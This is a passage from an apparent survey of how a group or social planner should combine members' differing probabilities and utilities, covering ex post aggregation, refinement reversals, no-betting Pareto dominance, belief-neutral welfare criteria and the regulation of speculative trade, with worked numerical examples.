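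Yang also considers a decision maker who consults several experts and uses their beliefs but not their values. If the decision maker follows every unanimous recommendation, and values an act more highly whenever all the experts do, Yang proves that pooling and updating can always be consistent only if the decision maker copies one expert. Requiring consistency only when the experts gave the same probability to every state that the news rules out allows linear pooling. The result about copying one expert does not apply to Dietrich's theorem, because minimal Pareto lets the group reject a recommendation that experts make for different reasons. Dietrich conjectures that adding the restricted Pareto condition to his own requirements would also leave one member in control of the group's beliefs.

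### Settling values without settling beliefs

Pivato and Tchouante question whether one principle should determine both beliefs and values. How much weight to give different people's interests is an ethical question, whereas what to believe depends on the evidence and how people obtained it. Pivato and his co-authors have proposed three unanimity conditions that make the group's utility a weighted sum of its members' utilities but barely constrain its probabilities.

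The condition in Mongin and Pivato separates two sources of uncertainty, such as a die and the weather. The members' preferences imply the same probabilities for the die but may imply different ones for the weather. Unanimity counts only when the weather is known and the die is not. The group must then share the members' probabilities for the die, but its probabilities for the weather can be unrelated to theirs. The restricted condition applies more widely, to any event on which the members' probabilities happen to coincide, including events made partly out of disputed ones, like G in the proof.

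Pivato (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, considers members who keep receiving evidence. The planner has to respect a unanimous preference only if it persists in the long run as the members update their beliefs. This condition also makes the planner a utilitarian, and the planner's beliefs need only be weakly compatible with the members'.

Pivato and Tchouante use *almost-objective uncertainty*, which requires neither a die nor a stream of evidence. The idea goes back to Henri Poincaré's explanation of why people with different beliefs about a roulette wheel give its numbers the same chances. Suppose the summer's rainfall will be between 0 and 1 metre. Ada thinks smaller amounts are more likely, so her probability density falls steadily from 2 to 0 over this range, while Ben's rises steadily from 0 to 2. The table gives their probabilities that a given decimal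 digit of the rainfall in metres will be 0.

| Digit | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| First | 19% | 1% |
| Second | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| Third | 10.09% | 9.91% |

The later the digit, the closer both people's probabilities for each of its values come to 10 per cent. An act that depends on a late enough digit is therefore almost a lottery for both of them. Under the condition, if all the members come to prefer one sequence of such acts to another as the digits get later, the planner must not come to prefer the reverse. If all the members rank some pair of lotteries the same way, the condition makes the group's utility a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with no negative weights. The result also covers many members who use a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

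Private information does little harm here, because learning that the summer will be dry, for example, barely changes the chances of a late digit. The planner also doesn't need to know anyone's exact probabilities, only that they belong to a suitably broad family. By contrast, the restricted condition requires the planner to identify events to which all the members assign exactly the same probability.

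However, these conditions protect very few of the agreements that members are likely to care about. Ada and Ben will never choose a crop based on the sixth decimal of the rainfall. The planner could give a dry summer a probability of 0.05, far below both of their forecasts, and reject a plan they both prefer without violating the condition on digits. The conditions support adding up utilities, but they do little to ensure that the planner respects what members agree on.

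Pivato and Tchouante offer a separate condition for groups that want their beliefs to reflect those of their members. When everyone ranks two outcomes in the same order, the group must respect any unanimous preference between bets that yield one or the other. If everyone maximizes expected utility, the group's probabilities must then be a weighted average of the members', with no negative weights. But this condition brings back the problem in the urn example. After drawing two white balls, Ada and Ben would both rather bet on an odd number than on an even one, and a planner who respected that preference would be certain to lose.

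## Judging by the planner's own probabilities

A planner can accept the members' values and still disagree with them about the facts. In the *ex post approach*, the planner combines the members' utilities for outcomes and then takes an expected value using the planner's own probabilities, P₀. Ross Starr, Richard Harris, Nancy Olewiler and Peter Hammond were among the economists who developed this approach in the 1970s and early 1980s. The planner gives an act *f* the value

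W(f) = P₀(s₁)·U₀(f(s₁)) + … + P₀(sₖ)·U₀(f(sₖ)), where U₀(x) = a₁U₁(x) + … + aₙUₙ(x).

The planner has one set of probabilities and one utility function, and so maximizes expected utility. If the weights are positive, the planner satisfies the ex post Pareto principle, because an outcome that every member prefers has a higher weighted sum of utilities. But because the formula leaves out the members' own probabilities, the planner may reject an act that every member wants.

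The name is slightly misleading, because the planner has to choose before anyone knows the state. Mongin observes that supporters of the approach care less about timing than about whether people's probabilities differ. If the planner and all the members have the same probabilities, these supporters accept the Pareto principle for acts as well.

### A project that both members want

Suppose a planner must decide whether a project involving Ann and Bob should go ahead. The project's results depend on an event E, and if it doesn't go ahead, both get 0.

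| | Utility if E happens | Utility if E doesn't happen | Expected utility by own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (gives E 0.9) | 3 | −5 | 2.2 |
| Bob (gives E 0.1) | −1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Sum | 2 | −4 | |

Both want the project. A planner who adds up their utilities expects a total of 2P₀(E) − 4(1 − P₀(E)) = 6P₀(E) − 4, so approves only if P₀(E) is above 2/3. If P₀(E) is one half, midway between the two forecasts, the expected total is −1 and the planner overrules them both.

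Ann and Bob would not both want the project if they shared a forecast, because Ann wants it only if E has a probability above 5/8 and Bob only if that probability is below 1/2. Some criteria withhold support from the project for this reason alone, without using a planner's probability. An ex post planner will sometimes approve it anyway. For example, at a probability of 0.8, Ann's expected gain of 1.4 outweighs Bob's expected loss of 0.6.

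The planner's decision also depends on the weights. If Bob counts twice as much as Ann, the planner needs a probability above 3/4 to approve. If he counts four times as much, the weighted total is −1 whether or not E happens, so the planner rejects the project whatever P₀ is.

Mongin and Pivato note that the ex post criterion requires only that the planner's utility for an outcome depend on the members' utilities for it, so the planner can favour equal outcomes rather than simply add up utilities. According to Mongin and Pivato, Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico pointed out that a planner concerned with equality of final outcomes will typically spend more on preventing pandemics, terrorist attacks and natural disasters than one concerned with equality of prospects. Such risks give everyone a small chance of harm, but badly harm only a few people if they occur.

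### Why treat forecasts differently from values

The usual argument for the ex post approach is that members should have less authority over facts than over their own values. As Mongin and Pivato present it, the planner can only accept a person's utilities, because they are neither correct nor incorrect, but can dispute a person's probabilities, because they can conflict with the evidence. The ex ante Pareto principle gives members the same authority over their probabilities as over their utilities. That seems too generous to Ann and Bob, since no body of evidence could make E both very likely and very unlikely.

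Hammond also argued that the approach keeps the planner consistent over time. Suppose a planner must divide a grain harvest between Ada and Ben, who each value a share of the grain at its square root. Ada puts the probability of a dry summer at 0.7, and Ben puts it at 0.4. A planner who adds up their expected utilities, each calculated from that person's own forecast, will promise Ada about 75 per cent of the grain if the summer is dry and 20 per cent if it is wet. Once everyone knows the summer is dry, the forecasts no longer differ, and the same planner, starting afresh, would divide the grain equally. An ex post planner plans an equal division from the start and has no reason to change it.

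This kind of consistency means giving up a plan that Ada and Ben both prefer. Before the summer, the unequal plan is worth about 0.74 to each of them, while an equal division is worth 0.71. The first planner can also avoid the reversal by keeping the promise. So Hammond's argument counts against planners who recalculate from scratch after every piece of news, but not clearly against those who can commit to a plan.

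### Where the planner's probabilities come from

Two ex post planners with the same values can disagree about Ann and Bob's project. One who gives E a probability of 0.7 approves it, and one who gives it 0.6 does not. Mongin complains that the ex post writers don't explain how to choose P₀, beyond the vague advice to consider all the relevant information. Because they give no rule for choosing it, their approach isn't refuted by the urn example, in which following the members' shared forecast is certain to lead to a mistake, but it is also rather uninformative.

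Mongin argues that an ex post planner needs to know more than what the members value, because their forecasts can reveal what they have seen. Mongin and Pivato give a three-state example, which can be pictured as a leak in a pipe. Everyone starts by giving the left end a 49 per cent chance, the middle 2 per cent and the right end 49 per cent. Ann then rules out the right end and Bob rules out the left, but neither tells anyone what they saw. Ann now gives the left end 96 per cent, Bob gives the right end 96 per cent, and both give the middle 4 per cent.

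A plan to repair both ends is worth 100 if the leak is at either end and 0 if it is in the middle. Its expected value depends on how the planner treats the two forecasts.

| How the planner chooses P₀ | Expected value of repairing both ends |
|---|---|
| Keep the original forecast | 98 |
| Average Ann's and Bob's new forecasts | 96 |
| Work out what each of them saw | 0 |

Only the last planner realizes that the leak must be in the middle. Ann and Bob both value the plan at 96, but this planner uses their opinions as evidence and overrules them on that basis.

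Evidence is rarely so conclusive, and when it isn't, the planner also needs to know where the forecasts came from. Suppose Ann and Bob both started with a probability of one half for E and then raised it to 0.6. At 0.6 each expects −0.2 from the original project, so neither wants it. If they both read the same report, the planner has no reason to go beyond 0.6 and rejects the project as well. But if they saw independent pieces of evidence, each piece multiplies the odds on E by 3/2. Together they make the odds 9 to 4, a probability of about 0.69, and a planner who adds up utilities should approve. The two forecasts are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the members' probabilities could give the right P₀ in both.

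This is a serious difficulty for any fixed averaging rule, including the one implicit in Isaac Levi's "robust" method. *The Instability of Robust Aggregation* (Hild 2001) describes this method, which evaluates an act using every combination of one member's probabilities with another member's utilities. With Ann's utilities, the project is worth 2.2 by her forecast and −4.2 by Bob's. With Bob's utilities, it is worth 0.8 by his forecast and −0.8 by Ann's. If all four values count equally, the total is −2, twice what a planner with a P₀ of one half would get. So in this version Levi's method amounts to averaging the forecasts and has the same difficulty with private evidence.

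Pivato and Tchouante deliberately separate the choice of P₀ from the weighing of people's interests, so the planner can investigate the facts by other means. This seems right for a planner with access to better evidence than the members have. It is less helpful to a committee with no outside evidence, which must still find a way to choose its probabilities.

### Overruling members about their own prospects

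Ceron and Vergopoulos think it paternalistic to set members' forecasts aside, and they also see a tension in the ex post approach. Its supporters want the group to maximize expected utility because they regard this as rational, yet they disregard the judgements of members who already do so. If those judgements deserve so little respect, it is unclear why the group should have to maximize expected utility at all.

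The ex post planner can reply that Savage's axioms require only coherence. Ann's and Bob's forecasts are each coherent, but someone who relied on both would expect E to happen and also not to happen. One can therefore ask a group to be coherent without accepting every coherent forecast. The planner also doesn't have to think that either member is irrational, since the evidence they happened to see may have misled them.

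The charge of paternalism is harder to answer when members agree for the same reasons. Suppose a different project gives Ann and Bob 1 each if E happens and −1 each if it doesn't. Both put E at 0.9, so each expects 0.8. A planner who puts E at 0.3 expects −0.4 for each of them, and must reject the project under the ex post approach. Under the restricted Pareto condition of Gilboa and colleagues, the planner would accept the shared probability of 0.9 and approve the project.

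Whether this planner is right depends largely on the reasons for the 0.3. If the planner has evidence that Ann and Bob lack, the obvious course is to show it to them, which may end the conflict. If that is impossible because the decision is urgent or the evidence is secret, overruling them could be reasonable. But if they have seen all the planner's evidence and still say 0.9, the planner's forecast is just one more opinion, and it is hard to see why it should decide a matter in which only Ann and Bob have a stake.

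Ceron and Vergopoulos also mention research in which mistaken beliefs do some good. A speculative bubble can revive a market that had broken down because sellers knew more than buyers about the quality of the goods. Ex post planners can count the benefits of the additional trade among the outcomes, so this seems to be an objection only to planners who assume that a trade based on mistaken beliefs must do harm.

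### How a finer description can reverse the ranking

The ex post approach depends on a sharp line between outcomes, where the planner defers to the members, and uncertain acts, where the planner need not. Critics including the philosopher John Broome have argued that no such line exists. The value to Ada of a good harvest, which the planner might count as an outcome, depends on prices, her health and much else that nobody knows yet. Her utility for the harvest already reflects her own forecasts of these things, so a planner who accepts that utility accepts the forecasts too.

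Hild defines a *refinement* of a decision problem as a description that adds detail to the states and outcomes but keeps each member's probabilities for the old states and expected utilities for the old acts. In his example, the directors of a company first consider only whether to build a plant in Europe. They then distinguish between a rise and a fall in the exchange rate, and later between large and small changes. With this added detail, they may see new options, such as insuring against a rise. But it doesn't change how much any director wants the plant, because each had already allowed for the exchange rate in the simpler description.

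The group's ranking can still change. Suppose the planner gives E a probability of one half in the earlier example, where Ann values the project at 2.2 and Bob values it at 0.8. If E happens, the outcome also depends on another event, F. Given E, Ann gives F a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1.

| Description of the project | Utilities for Ann and Bob | Ann expects | Bob expects | Planner's total |
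|---|---|---|---|---|
| It goes ahead | (2.2, 0.8) | 2.2 | 0.8 | 3 |
| It goes ahead, with or without E | E: (3, −1); not E: (−5, 1) | 2.2 | 0.8 | −1 |
| The same, with E divided by F | E and F: (2.5, 3.5); E without F: (7.5, −1.5); not E: (−5, 1) | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

In the first row, the planner treats the project as a sure outcome that both members like, so even the ex post Pareto principle favours it. The total becomes negative when the planner takes E into account, and positive again when the planner also takes F into account. The planner's probability for F makes no difference, because the utilities add up to 6 if E happens, whether or not F does.

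The two steps work in opposite directions because Ann and Bob each expect the result they like better on E and the result they like less on F. Their combined expectations about E therefore exceed what any single forecast would support. Ann's utility of 3 for E already included her pessimism about F, and Bob's −1 included his. Once F becomes explicit, the planner replaces their pessimism with a single forecast, and the total rises.

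Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2003), in *Flipping and ex post aggregation*, call such reversals flipping, and warn that they may continue for as long as information is added. In *Stable Aggregation of Preferences*, Hild shows that all ex post rules are unstable except some exceptional ones, none of which is Pareto optimal. If an unstable rule also ranks two options without regard to any others, some series of refinements will keep reversing the group's choice forever. Levi's robust method has similar problems, and Hild proves that it is stable only if it reduces to combining the members' own expected utilities.

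A defender of the ex post approach can answer that only the most detailed description counts and that the others are approximations. Savage's theory does treat outcomes as final in this sense. But no planner has such a description, and Mongin, who finds the criticism powerful, thinks that outcomes are never really final. A more practical answer is to add detail only where people disagree. If Ann, Bob and the planner all gave F the same probability, dividing E according to whether F occurs would leave the total at −1. So the planner can stop adding detail once everyone's forecasts agree on the remaining uncertainties. That may be possible for a plant whose profits depend mainly on the exchange rate, but it seems much less likely for a decision about a bridge or a war, where people disagree about almost every later consequence.

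Hild takes these results as a reason to prefer ex ante aggregation. Refinement leaves Ann's and Bob's own expected utilities unchanged, so their sum is 3 in every row of the table. Mongin and Pivato similarly suggest that if the ex ante principle prevails despite its faults, it will be because it has no real ex post rival. However, ex ante aggregation is stable because it accepts the members' forecasts at every level of detail without correcting them. It will therefore endorse a duel between two overconfident duellists under every description.

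### Dominance across members and dominance across states

Some conflicts between the planner and the members do not depend on P₀, because the planner respects statewise dominance and so favours any act whose outcome the planner considers better in every state. In the first table for the project, the Pareto principle compares options along each member's row, while statewise dominance compares them down each state's column. Ann and Bob both prefer the project, but if Bob counts four times as much as Ann, the planner considers its outcome worse in both states and rejects it whatever P₀ is. With equal weights, the project is better in one state and worse in the other, so the decision depends on P₀.

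Ceron and Vergopoulos weaken both principles in the same way. Under their condition of *weak dominance*, the group must rank one act at least as high as another only if every member does and the first act's outcome is also at least as good in every state. Anyone who accepts either of the full principles must accept this one. With some standard conditions on the group's preferences, and the assumption that everyone ranks enough options alike, they prove that the group's value for an act must have the form

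V(f) = γ·[α₁V₁(f) + … + αₙVₙ(f)] + (1 − γ)·V₀(f).

Here V₁ to Vₙ are the members' own expected utilities, V₀ is an expected utility calculated with P₀ and U₀, and γ lies between 0 and 1. The weights α₁ to αₙ are not negative and sum to 1. If γ is above 0, U₀ must be the average of the members' utilities, weighted by α₁ to αₙ. One can think of the planner as an extra member with weight 1 − γ.

With equal weights, Ann's and Bob's own expected utilities for the project average 1.5. A planner with a P₀ of one half values the project at −0.5. This is half the earlier total because this formula averages utilities instead of adding them. The group approves the project if 1.5γ − 0.5(1 − γ) > 0, which simplifies to γ > 1/4.

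The theorem leaves the source of P₀ open, but a stronger condition ties it to the members' probabilities. Suppose the group must also respect any preference that all members share, provided the planner's utilities support it when combined with each member's probabilities in turn. Then P₀ must be a weighted average of the members' probabilities, with no negative weights. This is linear pooling again, and it has the same problems with private evidence.

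If the members' utilities are diverse and those who influence the group have different probabilities, the compromise fully satisfies the Pareto principle only when γ is 1 and statewise dominance only when γ is 0. At values in between, it fully satisfies neither, and the weight on each member's utility depends on the state. With γ and P₀ both at one half, Ann's utility has a weight of 0.35 if E happens and 0.15 if it doesn't, and Bob's weights are the reverse. Ceron and Vergopoulos acknowledge that P₀ and U₀ are then no longer the group's beliefs and values in the usual sense.

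Choosing γ is also harder than their two examples suggest. With γ from 3/4 to 20/21, the group rejects the duel and favours both children's degrees, but only because each duellist puts his chance of winning at 85 per cent. If each put it at 95 per cent, he would expect 0.7 from the duel instead of 0.1, and the group would favour the duel at any γ above about 0.74, which includes every γ at which it favours the two degrees. To reject the duel however confident the men are, the group must use a γ of 2/3 or less, and it then prefers the contest that neither child wants.

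## Deciding which agreed bets count as improvements

A planner who doesn't know the right probability may still see, as in the duel, that no probability would justify what the members agreed to do. Economists built two tests on this idea, mainly to judge trades in financial markets. Under no-betting Pareto dominance, an agreed change counts as an improvement only if some shared forecast would support it. The belief-neutral criterion rejects a change that does harm under every reasonable forecast.

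### A shared probability that would justify the agreement

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, say that an act *f* no-betting-Pareto dominates an act *g* if two conditions hold:

- Every member affected by the change strictly prefers *f* to *g*, judging by their own probabilities and utilities.
- There is a single probability distribution under which all of these members would still prefer *f* to *g*.

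The change affects a member if the two acts give that member different utilities in at least one state. No member has to hold the shared probability, and it can lie outside the range of their forecasts. The test therefore accepts many agreements that the restricted Pareto condition doesn't cover because the members' probabilities differ.

For example, an entrepreneur gives her new company a 90 per cent chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. An investor who cares only about expected profit puts the chance at 30 per cent, and offers to supply the million dollars she needs for half the profit. The investor will gain $4.5 million if the company succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails, so the deal is worthwhile for the investor at any probability of success above about 18 per cent. The entrepreneur gains at any probability above zero. Both would accept the deal if they agreed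 that the chance was 50 per cent, so it passes the test even though their actual forecasts are far apart. The duel fails because each man needs his own chance of winning to be above 5/6, and both chances can't be that high at once.

The condition about a shared probability has an equivalent that doesn't mention probabilities. Give the affected members any weights λ₁ to λₙ that are not negative and sum to 1. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a suitable probability exists if and only if, for every such choice of weights, there is some state s in which

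λ₁u₁(f(s)) + … + λₙuₙ(f(s)) > λ₁u₁(g(s)) + … + λₙuₙ(g(s)).

An agreement therefore fails exactly when, under some choice of weights, the change brings no weighted gain in any state. Ann and Bob's project fails because giving Bob four times Ann's weight makes the weighted total −1 whether or not E happens.

The proof uses a game in which one player picks a state, the opponent picks a member, and the opponent pays the first player that member's gain in that state. Either player can choose at random, the first using a probability distribution over states and the opponent using a set of weights on members. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the largest average payment the first player can guarantee equals the smallest maximum the opponent can enforce. So if no set of weights keeps the average payment at or below zero in every state, some probability distribution over states gives every member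 a positive expected gain.

The relation is not transitive. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which member 1 is certain that the state is s₁ and member 2 is certain that it is s₂.

| Act | Member 1's utility in s₁, s₂ | Member 2's utility in s₁, s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| g | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| h | 2, −1 | −3, 2 |
| f | 4, −4 | −4, 4 |

Both members prefer f to h and h to g. The move from g to h passes the test, because both would gain if they gave s₁ a probability between 1/3 and 2/5. The move from h to f passes with any probability between 3/5 and 2/3. But the direct move from g to f fails, because member 1 gains only if the probability is above 1/2 and member 2 only if it is below 1/2. The relation still has no cycles, because each step must follow the preferences of every member it affects.

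Members might exploit this by splitting a bet into steps that each pass. Gayer and colleagues show that members could reach any agreed change this way if every combination of their separate prospects were available. Real trades are more limited, because they only redistribute the money that exists in each state. If members who dislike risk or are indifferent to it start with riskless incomes, no chain of approved trades of this kind can lead to a bet, because the first trade would already be a bet and so would not be approved.

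### The pillow bet and the belief-neutral criterion

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) begins with a bet between Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about what was inside a pillow. Joe thought the filling was natural down with probability 0.9, and Bob thought it was artificial with probability 0.9. They bet $100 and agreed that the winner would also pay $50 to replace the pillow, since they had to cut it open to settle the bet. Each man expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35, so both wanted to bet. But whatever the filling was, $100 would pass from one to the other and together they would be $50 poorer.

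The criterion uses a set of reasonable probabilities, normally all the weighted averages of the members' own. The planner calculates everyone's expected utility with the same probability, and repeats this for each probability in the set. There are two versions:

- If the planner has fixed weights for the members' utilities, one option is *belief-neutral superior* to another if its expected weighted sum is at least as high under every reasonable probability and higher under at least one.
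- Without fixed weights, an option is *belief-neutral inefficient* if, under every reasonable probability, some feasible alternative would make someone better off and nobody worse off. It is *belief-neutral efficient* if no such alternative exists under any reasonable probability.

If Joe and Bob are indifferent to risk and count equally, not betting is better, because the bet costs them $50 in total under any forecast. The bet is also inefficient without fixed weights, although the better alternative depends on the forecast. If the probability of natural down is 0.9, Joe expects to gain $35 and Bob to lose $85. Both would do better if they left the pillow intact and Bob paid Joe $80. If the probability is 0.1, Joe should pay Bob instead. If it is 0.5, each expects to lose $25, so both do better by calling off the bet.

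No-betting Pareto dominance doesn't rank these options. The bet is not an improvement, because Joe gains only if the probability of natural down is above 2/3 and Bob only if it is below 1/3. Calling off the bet isn't an improvement either, because both men want to bet. The two approaches differ in what the planner may assume. Brunnermeier and colleagues imagine a planner who already knows that some members' beliefs are distorted and therefore ignores members' own forecasts. Gilboa and colleagues let the planner decline to endorse a unanimous preference, but never overrule it.

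The belief-neutral criterion can also leave options unranked. Suppose Joe puts the probability that the filling is poisonous at 0.1 and Bob puts it at 0.9, and that removing a poisonous pillow would bring a benefit of $100 with no replacement to pay for. The bet would then produce an expected total gain if the probability of poison were above 1/3 and a loss if it were below. Joe's and Bob's probabilities fall on opposite sides of 1/3, so the criterion does not rank the options, and Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene.

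### A duel, a side bet and an insurance contract

A pure side bet is one that neither party needs as protection against a risk. Suppose Ada and Ben each have 100 coins whatever the weather, and each one's utility is the square root of the coins they have, so both dislike risk. Ada gives a dry summer a probability of 0.7 and Ben gives it 0.4. They bet 19 coins, and Ada wins if the summer is dry. The winner will have 119 coins, a utility of about 10.91, and the loser will have 81, a utility of 9. Ada's expected utility is 10.34 and Ben's is 10.15, so both expect to do better than the 10 they would have without the bet.

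Suppose two neighbours, Dora and Emil, are considering an insurance contract, and each one's utility is the square root of the coins they have. Dora's crop earns 196 coins in a dry summer and 4 in a wet one, while Emil's earns 4 in a dry summer and 196 in a wet one. Dora gives a dry summer a probability of 0.55, and Emil gives it 0.45. They agree that whoever has the good year will pay the other 96 coins, so each will have 100 coins either way. This raises each neighbour's expected utility from 8.6 to 10.

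| Agreement | Shared probabilities under which both gain | No-betting Pareto dominance | Belief-neutral criterion, with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duel | None | Not an improvement; unranked against no duel | Worse than no duel |
| Side bet | None: Ada needs a dry summer above 0.52, Ben below 0.48 | Not an improvement; unranked against no bet | Worse than no bet |
| Insurance contract | Dry summer between 1/3 and 2/3 | Improvement | Better than no contract |

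The belief-neutral verdict on the duel depends little on the weights. The duel has a negative expected total at every forecast considered, from 0.15 to 0.85 for the first man's chance of winning, unless one man counts at least 41 times as much as the other. Without fixed weights, the verdict depends on whether the men can pay each other. At a forecast of 0.85, the first man expects to gain 0.1 from fighting, so calling off the duel makes him worse off unless his opponent compensates him. If compensation is impossible, the duel is neither efficient nor inefficient by the belief-neutral criterion.

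The side bet is inefficient whatever the weights. If a dry summer has a probability of 0.7, for example, Ada would finish with 107.6 coins on average and Ben with 92.4. Both dislike risk, so they would rather have those amounts for certain.

The two tests differ more when the bettors are indifferent to risk and settling the bet costs nothing, as in Ann and Bill's dollar bet on the price of oil. That bet still fails the no-betting test, but the belief-neutral criterion classifies the result as efficient because the bet only moves money from one person to another. Under that criterion, a bet is inefficient when it creates waste or unwanted risk.

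### What separates insurance from speculation

Dora and Emil's contract removes a risk they already faced, while Ada and Ben's bet creates one. Gilboa and colleagues show that the no-betting test detects this difference in a simple setting with two states, two people with the same aversion to risk and a fixed total amount of money. If an agreed trade doesn't reverse which state is better for either person, it passes when it moves both people closer to having the same income in both states and fails when it moves both further away. An observer can check this without knowing either person's forecast.

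A bet between members who dislike risk can never pass if their incomes were certain before it. Each member would give up a certain income only if they expected to have more money on average, and under a shared forecast they cannot all expect more when the total is fixed.

With many states and many people, "closer to certainty" no longer has an obvious meaning. Gilboa and colleagues replace it with a condition about a bookmaker who knows the members' utilities for money but not their probabilities. If the bookmaker sees them accept a trade that no shared probability could justify, the bookmaker can design a set of side bets that some of them would accept, at small enough stakes, even if they all had certain incomes. Because these members strictly prefer to bet, the bookmaker can charge a fee and make a sure profit. If a shared probability could justify the trade, no such set of bets is guaranteed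 to work, because the members might all have the same forecast.

Many trades combine insurance with speculation. If Dora and Emil could exchange coins at even odds, they would trade beyond full insurance, which would give them 100 coins each in either summer. Dora would have about 120 in a dry summer and 80 in a wet one, and Emil would have the reverse. The sum of their utilities would be 19.9 in either summer, compared with 16 without trade and 20 with full insurance. But if Dora gave a dry summer a probability of 0.95 and Emil gave it 0.05, Dora would end up with more than 199 coins in a dry summer and less than one in a wet one. The sum would then be 14.9, which is worse than not trading.

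Brunnermeier and colleagues also conclude, more generally, that trade does more good than harm when the original risks are large and the disagreement is small. They apply this to the debate over new financial products, which make both hedging and speculation easier. The result of the no-betting test also depends on the starting point. A move to 120 and 80 coins passes if it starts from no trade but fails if it starts from 100 coins each.

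### Which forecasts the tests should consider

The no-betting test allows any shared probability, so its result depends heavily on which states the planner lists. Suppose someone adds a state to the duel in which both men miss and become lifelong friends, which each would value at 10. Both men give this state a probability of zero, but both would choose to fight under a shared forecast that made it likely, so the duel would count as an improvement. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say the planner must choose the states with care. The belief-neutral criterion avoids the problem when the reasonable probabilities are mixtures of the members' own, since every mixture also gives the new state a probability of zero.

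Gilboa and colleagues still prefer to allow any probability, because if the members disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and they may all be wrong. Their test also doesn't require the planner to find out what anyone believes, so members have less opportunity to misreport their beliefs.

Gayer and colleagues propose a stricter test, *Unanimity Pareto dominance*, under which everyone must gain according to each member's forecast. The test is meant to ensure good faith. If Ada trusts her own forecast, she should not offer Ben a bet that she expects him to lose. The investor's deal with the entrepreneur passes, because both gain under either forecast, 30 per cent or 90 per cent. If the entrepreneur also had to work 16 hours a day for three years, she would think the deal worthwhile at 90 per cent, but the investor, at 30 per cent, would think she was making a mistake. The deal would then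 pass the no-betting test but fail the stricter one.

Insurance can fail the stricter test too. If Dora gave a dry summer a probability of 0.3 and Emil gave it 0.7, both would want to sign their contract. But under Emil's probability, Dora's expected utility is 10.4 without the contract and lower with it. The stricter test is transitive, but it seems too demanding here, because the contract removes all the risk the two neighbours face. Gayer and colleagues favour the no-betting test for policy, since it rejects fewer trades and requires less information.

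The belief-neutral criterion can lead a planner to overrule members even when they don't bet with each other. Brunnermeier and colleagues apply it to seat belts. Suppose 100 motorists know that exactly five of them will have an accident, but each is certain of not being one of the five. A belt prevents $1,000 of damage in an accident and causes $20 of inconvenience, so every motorist would rather not wear one. Every mixture of their forecasts implies five accidents, so going without belts costs the group $5,000, while a compulsory belt law costs it $2,000. The law is therefore belief-neutral superior, although nobody wants it. This seems easier to defend than overruling a shared forecast, because the motorists' own beliefs about the total imply that some of them are mistaken about themselves.

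### Whether regulators should restrict speculative trade

The lawyer Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl have proposed an agency that would approve a new financial product only if people were likely to use it more for insurance than for gambling. Gilboa and colleagues are more cautious about policy, but they describe how a regulator might use their test. The parties to a large deal would list the possible states, their existing positions and the proposed payments, and name one forecast under which none of them would lose. The regulator would specify how much risk aversion a pension fund or a hedge fund should assume. Gilboa and colleagues find the case for such rules strongest for institutions that manage other people's money, which fits Nehring's view that unanimity carries less weight when the members are responsible for someone else.

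Duffie doubts that regulators could apply such distinctions. A trader speculating on an unusually pessimistic price forecast can make exactly the same trades as one with an ordinary forecast who is insuring against a loss they already face if the price falls. Dealers who stand ready to buy whatever their clients want to sell also take risks for profit, and they could not trade quickly if they had to establish each client's motive. On an anonymous exchange, a computer may divide one order among many buyers whose motives nobody knows.

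The no-betting test avoids part of this difficulty, because the regulator needs to know the parties' positions but not their motives. Learning those positions may be feasible for a merger or a large contract between two banks, but hardly for an exchange. Duffie also asks whether a trader should have to prove an existing exposure before hedging it, and why beliefs should count differently from tastes. Gayer and colleagues answer the second question much as the ex post planner does: evidence can count against a forecast but not against a taste.

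The tests can also give odd results when a regulator considers several trades together. Ann's deal to insure Cai and Bill's deal to insure Djal each pass the no-betting test, and each deal is between people with the same forecast. Together the deals fail, because no single forecast makes both Ann and Bill better off. Judging trades one at a time solves this problem but, as Crès and Tvede point out, creates another. The regulator would ban Ann's bet with Bill but might allow the same payments if each traded with someone else, so people would waste effort looking for partners who satisfied the rules.

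Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, identify a trade-off between the two tests. Requiring an improvement under many probabilities ranks few options, while allowing a different probability for each comparison can make the ranking intransitive. They find neither approach compelling, and instead measure how often a restriction on markets would help. In one of their examples, two people who assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to a state bet until each has 60 per cent of the goods in the state they think likelier and 40 per cent in the other. An equal division would be better for both only if that state's true probability were between about 0.45 and 0.55.

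For more realistic economies, Blume and colleagues simulate borrowing limits, transaction costs and restrictions on which assets people can trade. Crès and Tvede report that combinations of such measures produced substantial gains over unrestricted markets. Blume and colleagues see a strong initial case for a restriction if it helps under a wide range of possible true probabilities. A regulator can use this method without examining individual trades, but the conclusion depends on how well the simulated economy matches the real one.

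*Robust Social Planning* (2025) builds on the belief-neutral criterion by characterizing how a planner who fears that members' beliefs are distorted would choose a belief. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the no-betting test may be too narrow for people who don't hold a single probability. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) describe current policy proposals, from subsidies for gathering information to taxes on transactions, but the speculation they discuss arises from private information rather than opposed beliefs. A transaction tax would not require regulators to identify motives, but Dora and Emil would pay it on their insurance just as Ada and Ben would on their bet.

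## Using sets of probabilities instead of a single one

The belief-neutral criterion evaluates a change using several probability distributions. A group could do the same in all its decisions by replacing its single distribution with a set of them, called a *prior set*, and it could leave some pairs of acts unranked. Its members might have prior sets too, since limited evidence often supports a range of probabilities better than an exact one. Mongin's theorem and the one about Dick and Jane assume exact probabilities and complete rankings, so a group that relaxes these assumptions might avoid the theorems' conclusions.

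### Combining every belief with every value

Levi proposed that a group whose members disagree should suspend judgement among their probabilities and among their utilities. An option is *E-admissible* if it maximizes expected utility for at least one pair of a probability and a utility function that the group has not ruled out. If several options are E-admissible, the group chooses among them on other grounds.

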